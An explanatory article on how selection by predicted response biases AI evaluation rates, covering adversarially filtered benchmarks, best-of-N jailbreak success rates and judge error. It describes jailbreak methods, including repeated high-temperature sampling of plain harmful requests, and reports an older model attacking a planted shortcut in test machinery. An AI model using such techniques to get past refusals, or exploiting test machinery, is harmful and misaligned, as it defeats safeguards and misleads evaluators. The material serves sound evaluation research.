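# Inputs selected according to how a model is predicted to respond

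## What happens to a behavioural rate when inputs are chosen by predicted response

Developers and outside researchers test an AI language model by giving it inputs and counting how many of its responses show some behaviour, such as a wrong answer, an insult or a false report about its own work. The resulting rate depends on the model and on who picked the inputs, and very often that person chose them by predicting the response. For example, a benchmark author keeps questions that models tend to miss, and an attacker looks for prompts that get past a refusal. Rates measured on such inputs can differ greatly from the rate on messages that ordinary users send, and a little algebra gives the size and direction of the difference.

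OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, includes a test set of difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly. GPT-5.5 responded unsafely to 17.8% of the conversations in the harassment category. OpenAI also took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to the previous model and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns might violate its harassment policy, a rate roughly 320 times lower. In a further test, attackers could probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and OpenAI reported how often the model resisted the attacks in the worst case.

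Three readers who each saw only one of these results would reach different conclusions without making any arithmetic mistakes. One would think harassment is a common fault of GPT-5.5, another would think it is rare, and the third would learn something about determined opponents but nothing about ordinary users. OpenAI itself warned that error rates on the difficult set "are not representative of average production traffic".

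### From chosen inputs to a measured rate

A claim about a rate refers to some set of inputs, called the target population, such as all the messages a model will receive in its first month of use. The selector is the person, program or procedure that decides which inputs the model receives or which results count. Selected inputs are those a selector kept or created because of a prediction about how the model would respond.

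Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and compliance the next. Each input x therefore has an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that one sampled response to x shows the behaviour being tested. For harmful output this chance is often tiny but not zero, so anyone who samples often enough gets unsafe outputs from "safe" models, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out. The prevalence, E[p], is the average of p(x) over the target population. It equals the share of responses that show the behaviour when the tester draws inputs at random from that population.

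Now give every input a selection weight s(x), the relative chance that the selector uses it. Only the ratios matter; doubling every weight changes nothing. If x has frequency q(x) in the target population, it makes up a share q(x)·s(x)/E[s] of the test, because dividing by the average weight makes the shares add up to one. Multiply each share by p(x), add over all inputs, and the expected rate in the test is

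observed rate = E[p·s] / E[s]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so Cov(p,s) = E[p·s] − E[p]·E[s]. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Substituting for E[p·s] gives

observed rate = E[p] + Cov(p,s) / E[s]

The first term is the prevalence and the second is the bias. Selecting inputs at random gives zero covariance, and so no bias. If the predictions have any skill, choosing inputs that are predicted to cause failures makes the measured rate too high, and avoiding those inputs makes it too low. If the predictions have no skill, the measured rate will on average equal the prevalence, even when the evaluator tries hard to find failures.

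Survey statisticians know this result well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it for samples in which s is 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else. Meng stresses that the identity needs no assumption about probability, since it only rewrites the error. But the test inputs must belong to the target population. If an attacker composes a string that no ordinary user will ever send, no weight s(x) connects the result to ordinary use.

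### A worked example

Suppose 1% of prompts are fragile, meaning that a model fails on them 20% of the time, and the other 99% are sturdy, with a failure rate of 0.01%. The prevalence of failure is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.21%. A filter built to flag prompts that look likely to cause a failure flags 90% of the fragile prompts and, wrongly, 5% of the sturdy ones.

Of a million prompts, 10,000 are fragile and 990,000 are sturdy. The filter flags 9,000 of the fragile prompts and 49,500 of the sturdy ones. These 58,500 flagged prompts lead to about 1,805 failures, a rate of 3.1%. The 941,500 unflagged prompts lead to about 294 failures, a rate of 0.03%. The identity gives the same rate for flagged prompts. Dividing the covariance of 0.00168 by the average weight of 0.0585 gives 0.0288, and adding the prevalence of 0.0021 gives 0.0309.

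The flagged prompts overstate the prevalence about fifteenfold, and the unflagged prompts understate it about sevenfold. The overstatement is this large even though about 85% of the flagged prompts are sturdy. With a perfect filter, the measured rate would be 20%.

Testing more flagged prompts does not remove the bias. With 100,000 of them, the measured rate is 3.1% with a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox and illustrates it with survey data from the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In the filter example, the correlation between a prompt being flagged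 and the model failing on it is about 0.16, roughly thirty times as strong. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's identity to the 2024 election, adds that in close races the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if the sampled fraction and the correlation stay fixed.

### Shifting traffic and leaked questions

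Two other problems also make a test rate misleading, and people easily confuse them with selection by predicted response.

Ordinary distribution shift also changes the weights on inputs, so the identity still applies, but nobody sets those weights by forecasting the model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists several reasons why next month's conversations may differ from last month's, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons. The resulting covariance between the weights and the behaviour may be positive, negative or close to zero, and an evaluator has to measure it to find out. Selection by predicted response is meant to produce a covariance in a known direction. That covariance also depends on the model, so the same fixed prompts can carry a large bias for the model whose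 failures guided the choice and hardly any for its successor.

The other problem is leakage of test questions into training data. Leakage changes p(x) only on the leaked questions, because the model has already trained on them, and it can do so even if the weights are perfectly fair. Even a random draw from the target population misleads if the model trained on that draw. Selection and leakage can occur together, and an evaluator has to deal with them separately. When OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attack prompts for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, it took half of them from an attacker program whose output it had kept out of Astra's training. This guards against leakage but not against selection, since all the prompts were written to succeed.

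### Noise in the first measurement, and in the judge

People who select prompts by predicted response often base the prediction only on an earlier result, running each prompt once and keeping the ones that failed. This leads to regression to the mean, the tendency of a result picked for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, explain it with two exams. A student with an extremely high midterm score will on average do less well in the final without having become any less able, because the midterm score was partly due to luck that doesn't carry over.

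In the fragile-and-sturdy example, prompts that failed once have an observed failure rate of 100% because they were selected for failing. About 95% of them are fragile, so on a second run they fail about 19% of the time. The fall from 100% to 19% is regression to the mean, not an improvement in the model. The remaining gap between 19% and the prevalence of 0.21% would persist on further runs, because these prompts really are far more likely to fail than average.

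*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that propose several changes to themselves, measure each one and keep the best. If a fraction h² of a candidate's measured lead over the average is real, and the measurements have no shared error, the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by (1 − h²) times its expected lead. If h² is one half, half the lead disappears on a fresh test. Adding candidates increases the expected lead, and with it the overstatement.

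Sorting on noise can even produce a spurious effect. *Regressive research*, which deals with experiments on unconscious mental processes, considers the extreme case of an awareness test no better than a coin toss. Researchers who use this test to select "unaware" participants will find that the group performs well on the task, and will wrongly conclude that people can do it without awareness.

Somebody also has to decide whether a given response shows the behaviour at all. That person or model is the judge, and judges make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected measured rate as

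TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR the share of true failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as failures. Put in a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, which sounds respectable. On flagged prompts the measured rate moves from 3.1% to 3.7%. On a random sample it moves from 0.21% to 1.2%, nearly six times too high. So the sample with no selection bias suffers most from the judge, simply because nearly everything in it is harmless and there is so much to misread.

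A judge can also make different kinds of error on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors differ between the two. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5, which scored lower than its predecessor on hateful content. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation.

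### Which questions selection spoils, and which it serves

The usefulness of a measurement depends on its estimand, the real-world quantity it is meant to estimate. People use selected inputs to find out how often a behaviour occurs, whether it can occur at all or under attack, and which of two models is better, and selection affects each of these measurements differently.

When inputs are chosen by predicted response, the measured rate can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, unless the tester knows the selection weights and can divide them out, a technique called importance sampling. A random sample avoids this problem. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that testing under a fixed reference distribution, while it preserves prevalence, loses resolution when events are rare. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic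 failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million will probably miss. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that a released model gets more calls than any test made, on more varied inputs, so a behaviour that testers never saw can appear after release.

Selection is the right tool for finding out whether a behaviour can occur. In the worked example, a thousand random prompts contain about two failures on average, with a 12% chance of containing none, while a thousand flagged prompts contain about 31. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much red teaming, in which testers attack a system to uncover its faults, as a kind of "existence proof", because one real failure shows that the behaviour can occur, however the tester found it.

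A search that turns up nothing shows only that this selector, with this budget, found nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and planted a shortcut in surrounding machinery that the model was not supposed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI added that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every such boundary in real settings. For the same reason, any claim about worst-case robustness (how well a model holds up against the most damaging input an adversary can find) has to state the adversary's means, including whether the adversary may revise an attack after seeing the model's replies.

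Comparison is the awkward one. Applying the identity to models A and B and subtracting gives

observed gap = E[p_A] − E[p_B] + Cov(p_A − p_B, s) / E[s]

If the selector predicts both models equally well, meaning that s has the same covariance with p_A as with p_B, the last term is zero and the measured gap equals the true gap, even though both rates are badly inflated. Survey researchers rely on a similar effect. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) finds that big self-selected surveys give misleading estimates of the overall vaccination rate but may still, with proper use, reveal comparative patterns.

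Comparing two models on selected inputs can mislead if the selector was based on only one of them. Let A be the model in the worked example, and let B have the same prevalence but a different 1% of fragile prompts, which the filter flags at the same rate as other prompts. On the flagged prompts, A fails 3.1% of the time and B fails 0.18% of the time. B therefore looks seventeen times safer, although the two models are equally safe overall.

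Real models share many of their weaknesses, so the distortion in practice is presumably milder than that, but it consistently favours a new model over the older ones used to select the inputs. OpenAI tested Astra on fixed attack prompts that came from programs instructed to break earlier GPT models, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused those prompts less often than Astra did. OpenAI says this result is expected given how the prompts were designed. Some of Astra's lead is probably real, since it also did better against attackers that adjusted to its answers, but the fixed prompts alone cannot show how much.

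## Benchmarks built from questions that models answered wrongly

A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, which developers use to score a model and rank it against others. It stops being informative once every good model gets nearly everything right, and the University of Sydney (2026) reports that chatbots score above 90% on popular tests. One remedy, called adversarial filtering, is to write many questions, run some current models on them and keep only the questions they miss. This produces hard tests, but the selection also partly determines in advance the first scores on them.

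### Filtering step by step

The makers first collect candidate questions, each with an answer they believe is correct. They run one or more filter models on every candidate and discard the questions that the models get right. People may then review the remaining questions. After that the questions stay fixed, so the benchmark is a static test set for every later model, meaning that it existed before the model did.

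When the makers of a benchmark use several models to select questions, the way they combine the models' answers can greatly affect the first scores on the test. Suppose each of five models has a 50% chance of getting a question right, independently of the others. If the makers keep a question only when all five models miss it, they will keep this one about 3% of the time. If they keep a question when at least one model misses it, they will keep this one about 97% of the time. The makers could describe either test as "questions that AI models got wrong", even though the first scores on the two may be at opposite ends of the scale.

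Filtering makes it easier to tell which of two models is better. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 0.5% of ordinary questions. On 1,000 random questions, they would make about ten and five mistakes, a difference that chance could easily produce. If filtering makes mistakes twenty times as common for both models, the counts become 200 and 100, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce.

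Questions that every model answers correctly do not help in comparing models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing firm's composite index leaves out 30 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark, because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 50% on the hard subset and 71% on the full set. Because the firm still runs all 70 problems, anyone can convert one score into the other. Without scores on the easy problems, nobody could tell how much leaving them out had lowered a model's score.

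*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes several early uses of this technique, which predates chatbots. SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice test of common sense, used one model to write wrong options and another to filter out easy questions. HellaSwag repeated the process in 2019 with better models as the filter. AFLite, introduced in 2020, is a general algorithm for removing easy examples from an existing dataset. The question writers for Adversarial NLI, also from 2020, saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly and had an incentive to make it fail.

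### Eighteen models as filters

Phang and colleagues studied whether the choice of filter biases the resulting test, using 18 language models of the time and four English datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

They adapted AFLite as the filter. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the text, each using a different random portion of the training data. If a large enough share of these classifiers answered a test question correctly, they removed the question. They repeated this until a round removed little, though in most cases the first round had already removed more than half of the test. They did this with each of the 18 models as the filter, then separately trained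 all 18 in full and scored every model on every filtered set.

Stronger filters lowered the scores of almost every model on all four datasets. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter improved, perhaps because the strong filters had removed questions that weak models get wrong. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on unfiltered MNLI, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with one of the strongest models. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on both inference datasets, where guessing gives about 33%.

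The narrow spread of scores matters more than how low they are, because a few questions can change the ranking when the best and worst models are ten points apart and both are close to guessing. On MNLI and SNLI, the ranking changed greatly with the choice of filter. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, scores stayed well above chance and stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

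Models also did worse when the filter was built from the same pretrained model as they were. With such a filter, every model dropped several places in the ranking except the weakest, which stayed last. The filter and the tested model were trained separately on the task, so the shared weakness must have come from pretraining. In the terms of the previous section, the selection weights had a higher covariance with the failures of models that shared the filter's pretraining than with those of other models. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in Adversarial NLI. RoBERTa-Large, which question writers had targeted in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored at chance. They drew no firm conclusion from this because question writers had targeted only two of the models they tested.

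These results come from older models, which had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters and needed training on each task before they could do it at all. The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a current benchmark. But neither the mechanism nor the advice from Phang and colleagues depends on model size. They advised against measuring a filtered test's difficulty with the models used to filter it.

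### Wrong answer keys get through the filter

MNLI and SNLI include five people's separate judgements on each test question, and the makers accepted a question if at least three of the five agreed. The stronger the filter, the less these people agreed about the remaining questions. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

These benchmarks can be expected to contain mislabelled questions, because a question survives the filter when the model's answer differs from the key, whether the model or the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of 10,000 candidate questions have wrong keys. If the model disagrees with the key on 95% of those 500 questions, and matches it on the rest by making the same mistake as the question writer, the filter keeps 475 of them. The share of mislabelled questions in the benchmark then depends on how many of the 9,500 correctly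 labelled questions also survive.

| Sound questions that models miss | Sound questions kept | Mis-keyed questions kept | Mis-keyed share of the test | Score of a model that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 475 | 14% | 86% |
| 10% | 950 | 475 | 33% | 67% |
| 1% | 95 | 475 | 83% | 17% |

Filtering multiplies the odds that a question has a wrong key by the model's miss rate on wrongly keyed questions divided by its miss rate on correctly keyed ones. If the odds start at 1 to 19 and the model misses 95% of wrongly keyed questions and 30% of correctly keyed ones, the odds after filtering are 1 to 6. With a better model that misses only 10% of the correctly keyed questions, they are 1 to 2. Benchmarks will therefore get worse each year as the models in the filter improve, even if question writers are no more careless than before. Requiring several models to all miss a question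 increases the ratio further, because a wrong key causes nearly all of them to be marked wrong at once.

Careful checking of the survivors can undo this, but it has to be more careful than the checking an unfiltered test would need.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025. It has 2,500 public questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, from nearly 1,000 experts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading models attempted each question before its author could submit it. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about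 13,000 questions reached human reviewers.

In that paper, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design", and the University of Sydney gives the same explanation for the gap between HLE and other tests. Regression to the mean partly explains why the scores were above zero.

In about four out of five logged attempts, the models of early 2025 answered well enough to disqualify the question. The 8% describes only the remaining fifth, so it doesn't measure how little those models knew. The four-in-five rate isn't a fair estimate of their knowledge either, because the question writers were trying to defeat the models and could see their answers, rework a question and try again.

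The low score probably arose because most of the questions were hard for models of the time, not just for the particular models in the filter. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came out after the questions had been collected, and they scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text-only part. If the questions had merely exploited the oddities of a few older models, these newer ones should have done far better.

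#### The audit and the reply

Some questions in Humanity's Last Exam were hard because their official answers were wrong. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the answer key when it tried its own agent on the exam. It then used expert reviewers and AI analysis to examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and found that published research directly contradicted the official answer for about 29% of them, plus or minus four points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Phan and colleagues confirm that reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

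The makers replied in a revised version of their paper. In their own checks, experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on 18% of a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to count disputed questions. The experts can also be mistaken, so none of these figures is an exact count of wrong answers in the key. The makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep correcting.

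The filter could have turned an ordinary error rate into a disputed share of 15%, even if the question authors were not careless. About 19% of the logged attempts passed the filter. If 15.4% of the questions that passed had wrong answer keys, and the filter passed 95% of all questions with wrong keys, then only about 3% of the candidates had wrong keys to begin with. This estimate is rough because it treats every attempt as a separate question and ignores the human review that followed.

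If 15.4% of the benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%. A score in the nineties would be a bad sign, because the model would have to match some of the wrong keys, either by making the same mistakes or by having trained on the published answers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts' scores at around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15% of the keys.

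The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since issued HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Cleaning should raise scores even if no model improves. For example, a model that scores 60% on a test where 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong would score 71% after those questions are removed, assuming it never matched a wrong key.

#### From 8% to 74%

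Scores on the exam rose quickly. Live Science reports that the best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October on HLE-Diamond, where models work without tools.

These figures are not directly comparable, because tools help models look up facts and do calculations, and HLE-Diamond contains different questions from the full exam. Artificial Analysis warns that its HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with its earlier HLE scores, which covered only the 2,158 text-only questions. The public questions have also been online since early 2025, so some models may have trained on them. The exam's makers keep a private set of questions to check for this.

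Even so, a rise from 8% to 74% is far too large to attribute to noise or to the filter lowering only the older models' scores. Models in late 2026 can therefore answer many expert questions that every model in the filter got wrong.

The rise is larger than it would be over all the attempts, because the filter removed the questions on which models had the least left to gain. If the 2,500 published questions are typical of the roughly 19% that passed the filter, a gain of 66 points on them adds only about 12 points to a score over all the attempts. Models' improvement on experts' questions in general is probably closer to 12 points, while the 66-point figure applies to the hardest fifth.

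HLE also provides little evidence about whether AI will soon run out of difficult questions. If its makers repeated the procedure today with current models in the filter, scores on the new exam would again start very low, even though the models would be far more capable. A larger share of the new exam would probably be faulty, because more capable models would filter out more of the sound questions but few of those with wrong answer keys.

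### Humanity's First Exam

Models can still score highly on a filtered benchmark. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that people find easy but at least one model had failed, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four similar prompts. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try.

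The filter was loose. Five models answered each seed, the first prompt in a family, four times, and one wrong answer among the 20 was enough to keep it. A prompt that every model gets right 97% of the time would get through this filter 46% of the time. For the other prompts in a family, the panel grew to seven models, which gave 28 chances to fail, so a prompt with the same accuracy would get through 57% of the time. One of the models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, so a prompt could get in even if the leading models always answered it correctly. HLE required every model to fail, or all but one on multiple-choice questions. This difference in rules, together with the easier subject matter, explains much of why first scores were 8% on HLE and 97% on this exam, although both consist of questions that AI got wrong.

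Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they counted a family as passed only if a model answered all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. By this measure, the top five models passed 86% of families on average. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, only 61% of families would pass, so the mistakes must cluster on particular prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model answered wrongly on all six tries.

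A consistency score also magnifies any bias from the selection. If errors were independent, cutting the error rate from 3% to 1.5% would raise the single-try score from 97% to 98.5% and the 16-answer score from 61% to 79%. The effect is smaller in the real data because errors cluster. The 86% is still a poor estimate of how reliably the best models handle simple everyday tasks, and Kelly and colleagues say that their prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

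They were much stricter about faulty questions than the makers of HLE. Of 251 families that had passed a check on human volunteers, they threw out 115 (46%) in an audit because the wording or picture was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong, or the similar prompts had changed the task. The 46% isn't a rate of wrong answer keys, but it suggests how many defective questions a search for failures can gather. After the audit, an AI judge found that only 3% of the models' remaining wrong answers might be defensible.

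Selection also affected the human baseline, but in the opposite direction. Four people attempted each seed, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the seeds that at least three people solved. Human accuracy was 80.3% before this selection and 90.8% on the final seeds. Regression to the mean applies here too, so new volunteers would probably score a little lower on the final seeds.

#### Did the filter favour anyone?

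None of the 18 tested models was used in the filter, so the exam avoids the most obvious form of the penalty that Phang and colleagues found. Kelly and colleagues also point out that models did about as well on the seeds as on the similar prompts. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the similar prompts were also kept only if a panel model failed on them. Unfiltered similar prompts would have been a better control.

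Models related to the filter models are a harder problem. Google and Anthropic each supplied three of the seven models on the panel, and OpenAI supplied one. OpenAI's models took three of the top four places for consistency. They may well be the best at these tasks, but the prompts would also be slightly unfair to newer Gemini and Claude models if those models inherit weaknesses from the earlier ones that failed the prompts. The published results cannot separate these two explanations. Comparing scores on prompts that only one company's models had failed would help to do so.

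Some evidence suggests that the unfairness is small. Models from different companies often fail the same prompt, and a weakness that most of the models share has little effect on their ranking. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. That prompt accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three together accounted for 11.

The exam is most useful for locating models' weaknesses. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, though that share reflects the makers' choice of prompts, 58% of which include a picture. A comparison within one model is safer because the prompts stay the same. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision. Longer reasoning evidently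 does little to help a model that has misread the picture. A random sample of easy questions would have needed to be enormous to reveal this, because the model would have answered nearly all of them correctly at either setting.

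## Attack success rates that count the best of many attempts

The makers of a filtered benchmark select questions before the test, but researchers who test attacks on a model often select afterwards, collecting many responses to each request and counting only the most harmful one. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, for example by rewording the request or changing the settings under which the model runs. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. Published studies differ widely in how many attempts they allow per goal.

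### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand α, which depends on three choices. The goal distribution determines which harmful requests the claim covers. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful, as judged in principle by a perfect expert. The attack conditions specify what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. An actual test uses a finite list of requests in place of the goal distribution and a fallible judge in place of the expert.

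Two success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two estimands makes sense as evidence for the claim. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. They use a medical trial to illustrate a failure of coherence. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the standard treatment, that does not show the new drug is better. Adding patients or running a significance test would not help, because the two numbers measure different things.

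### 392 chances against one

Their main example of this mistake comes from Huang and colleagues, who in 2023 compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The Huang group's own attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The group reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

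Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a judge then decided whether it was a success. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps and then drew a single response to the final prompt. Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response is.

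The size of this advantage is easy to work out. If a response succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the responses are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per response | Best of 1 | Best of 49 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 32% |
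| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A request that works only 1% of the time will almost always count as a success if the attacker gets 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which GCG also gets 392 attempts, taken from the 500 prompts it produced during its run, and succeeds if any of them worked. Generation Exploitation might still have the higher success rate in that comparison, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

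They also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, then added two higher temperatures. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Most of the apparent gain on that model came from repetition. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly, so the settings do matter for some models.

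The best-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays flat if the successes are spread over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate is 20%, and so is the best-of-49 rate, because repetition changes nothing. Suppose that at a high temperature every request succeeds 20% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. The real change was milder. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also raised the chance for some from practically zero to a small one, and even a small chance per attempt can make at least one success in 49 likely.

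For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula can give the wrong answer. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the success chance varies between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. When k is large, the share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded shrinks in proportion to k^(−a). A small a means that many requests have a success chance close to zero, so this share shrinks slowly. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the average chance per attempt is 9%. A hundred attempts would then succeed on about 74% of requests and a thousand on about 89%. If every request had the same 9% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed on practically all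 of them.

### Repeating the plain request

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per request but sending the unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified requests scored 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, the score rose to 0.83. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

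The figures 0.83 and 0.88 are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges. With 160 requests, sampling error alone gives the 0.83 a margin of about six points either way. Still, these results give little reason to believe that most of the 17 methods did better than simply trying repeatedly.

A more serious concern is that some of that 83% may have been false positives, because models often produce garbled text at a temperature of 2.0 and a judge may mistake it for compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the software's default, in which Llama 2 7B Chat received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. No request succeeded on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a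 trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model, Qwen3, that followed a written scoring guide. An informal manual review put it at about 42%.

So repetition does work as an attack, although more than half of the highest figure was probably an artifact of the check. An attack can also score zero on single attempts and still reach 50% after a hundred. A request with a 0.7% chance of success per attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, but 50 such requests, tried once each, will most likely all fail.

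The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how easily anyone can break a current system. They still illustrate a counting error that can arise with any model whose responses vary.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse which of two attacks ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one response per goal, and a method that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with up to 25. When they allowed both methods up to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses can't explain the whole reversal. Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that makes random changes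 to the text was weaker than another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, errors by the judge can make them incomparable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, but their measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's error rates differ between them. The judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

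An evaluator who knows both error rates can turn the formula for the measured rate, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), around to recover the true one:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives the correct figure of 50% for both systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the error rates from a set of responses labelled by both people and the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one such set for several models requires justification. In this example, if the evaluator averaged the judge's error rates over the two systems, the correction would widen the false gap between them, changing 46% and 60% to 38% and 62%.

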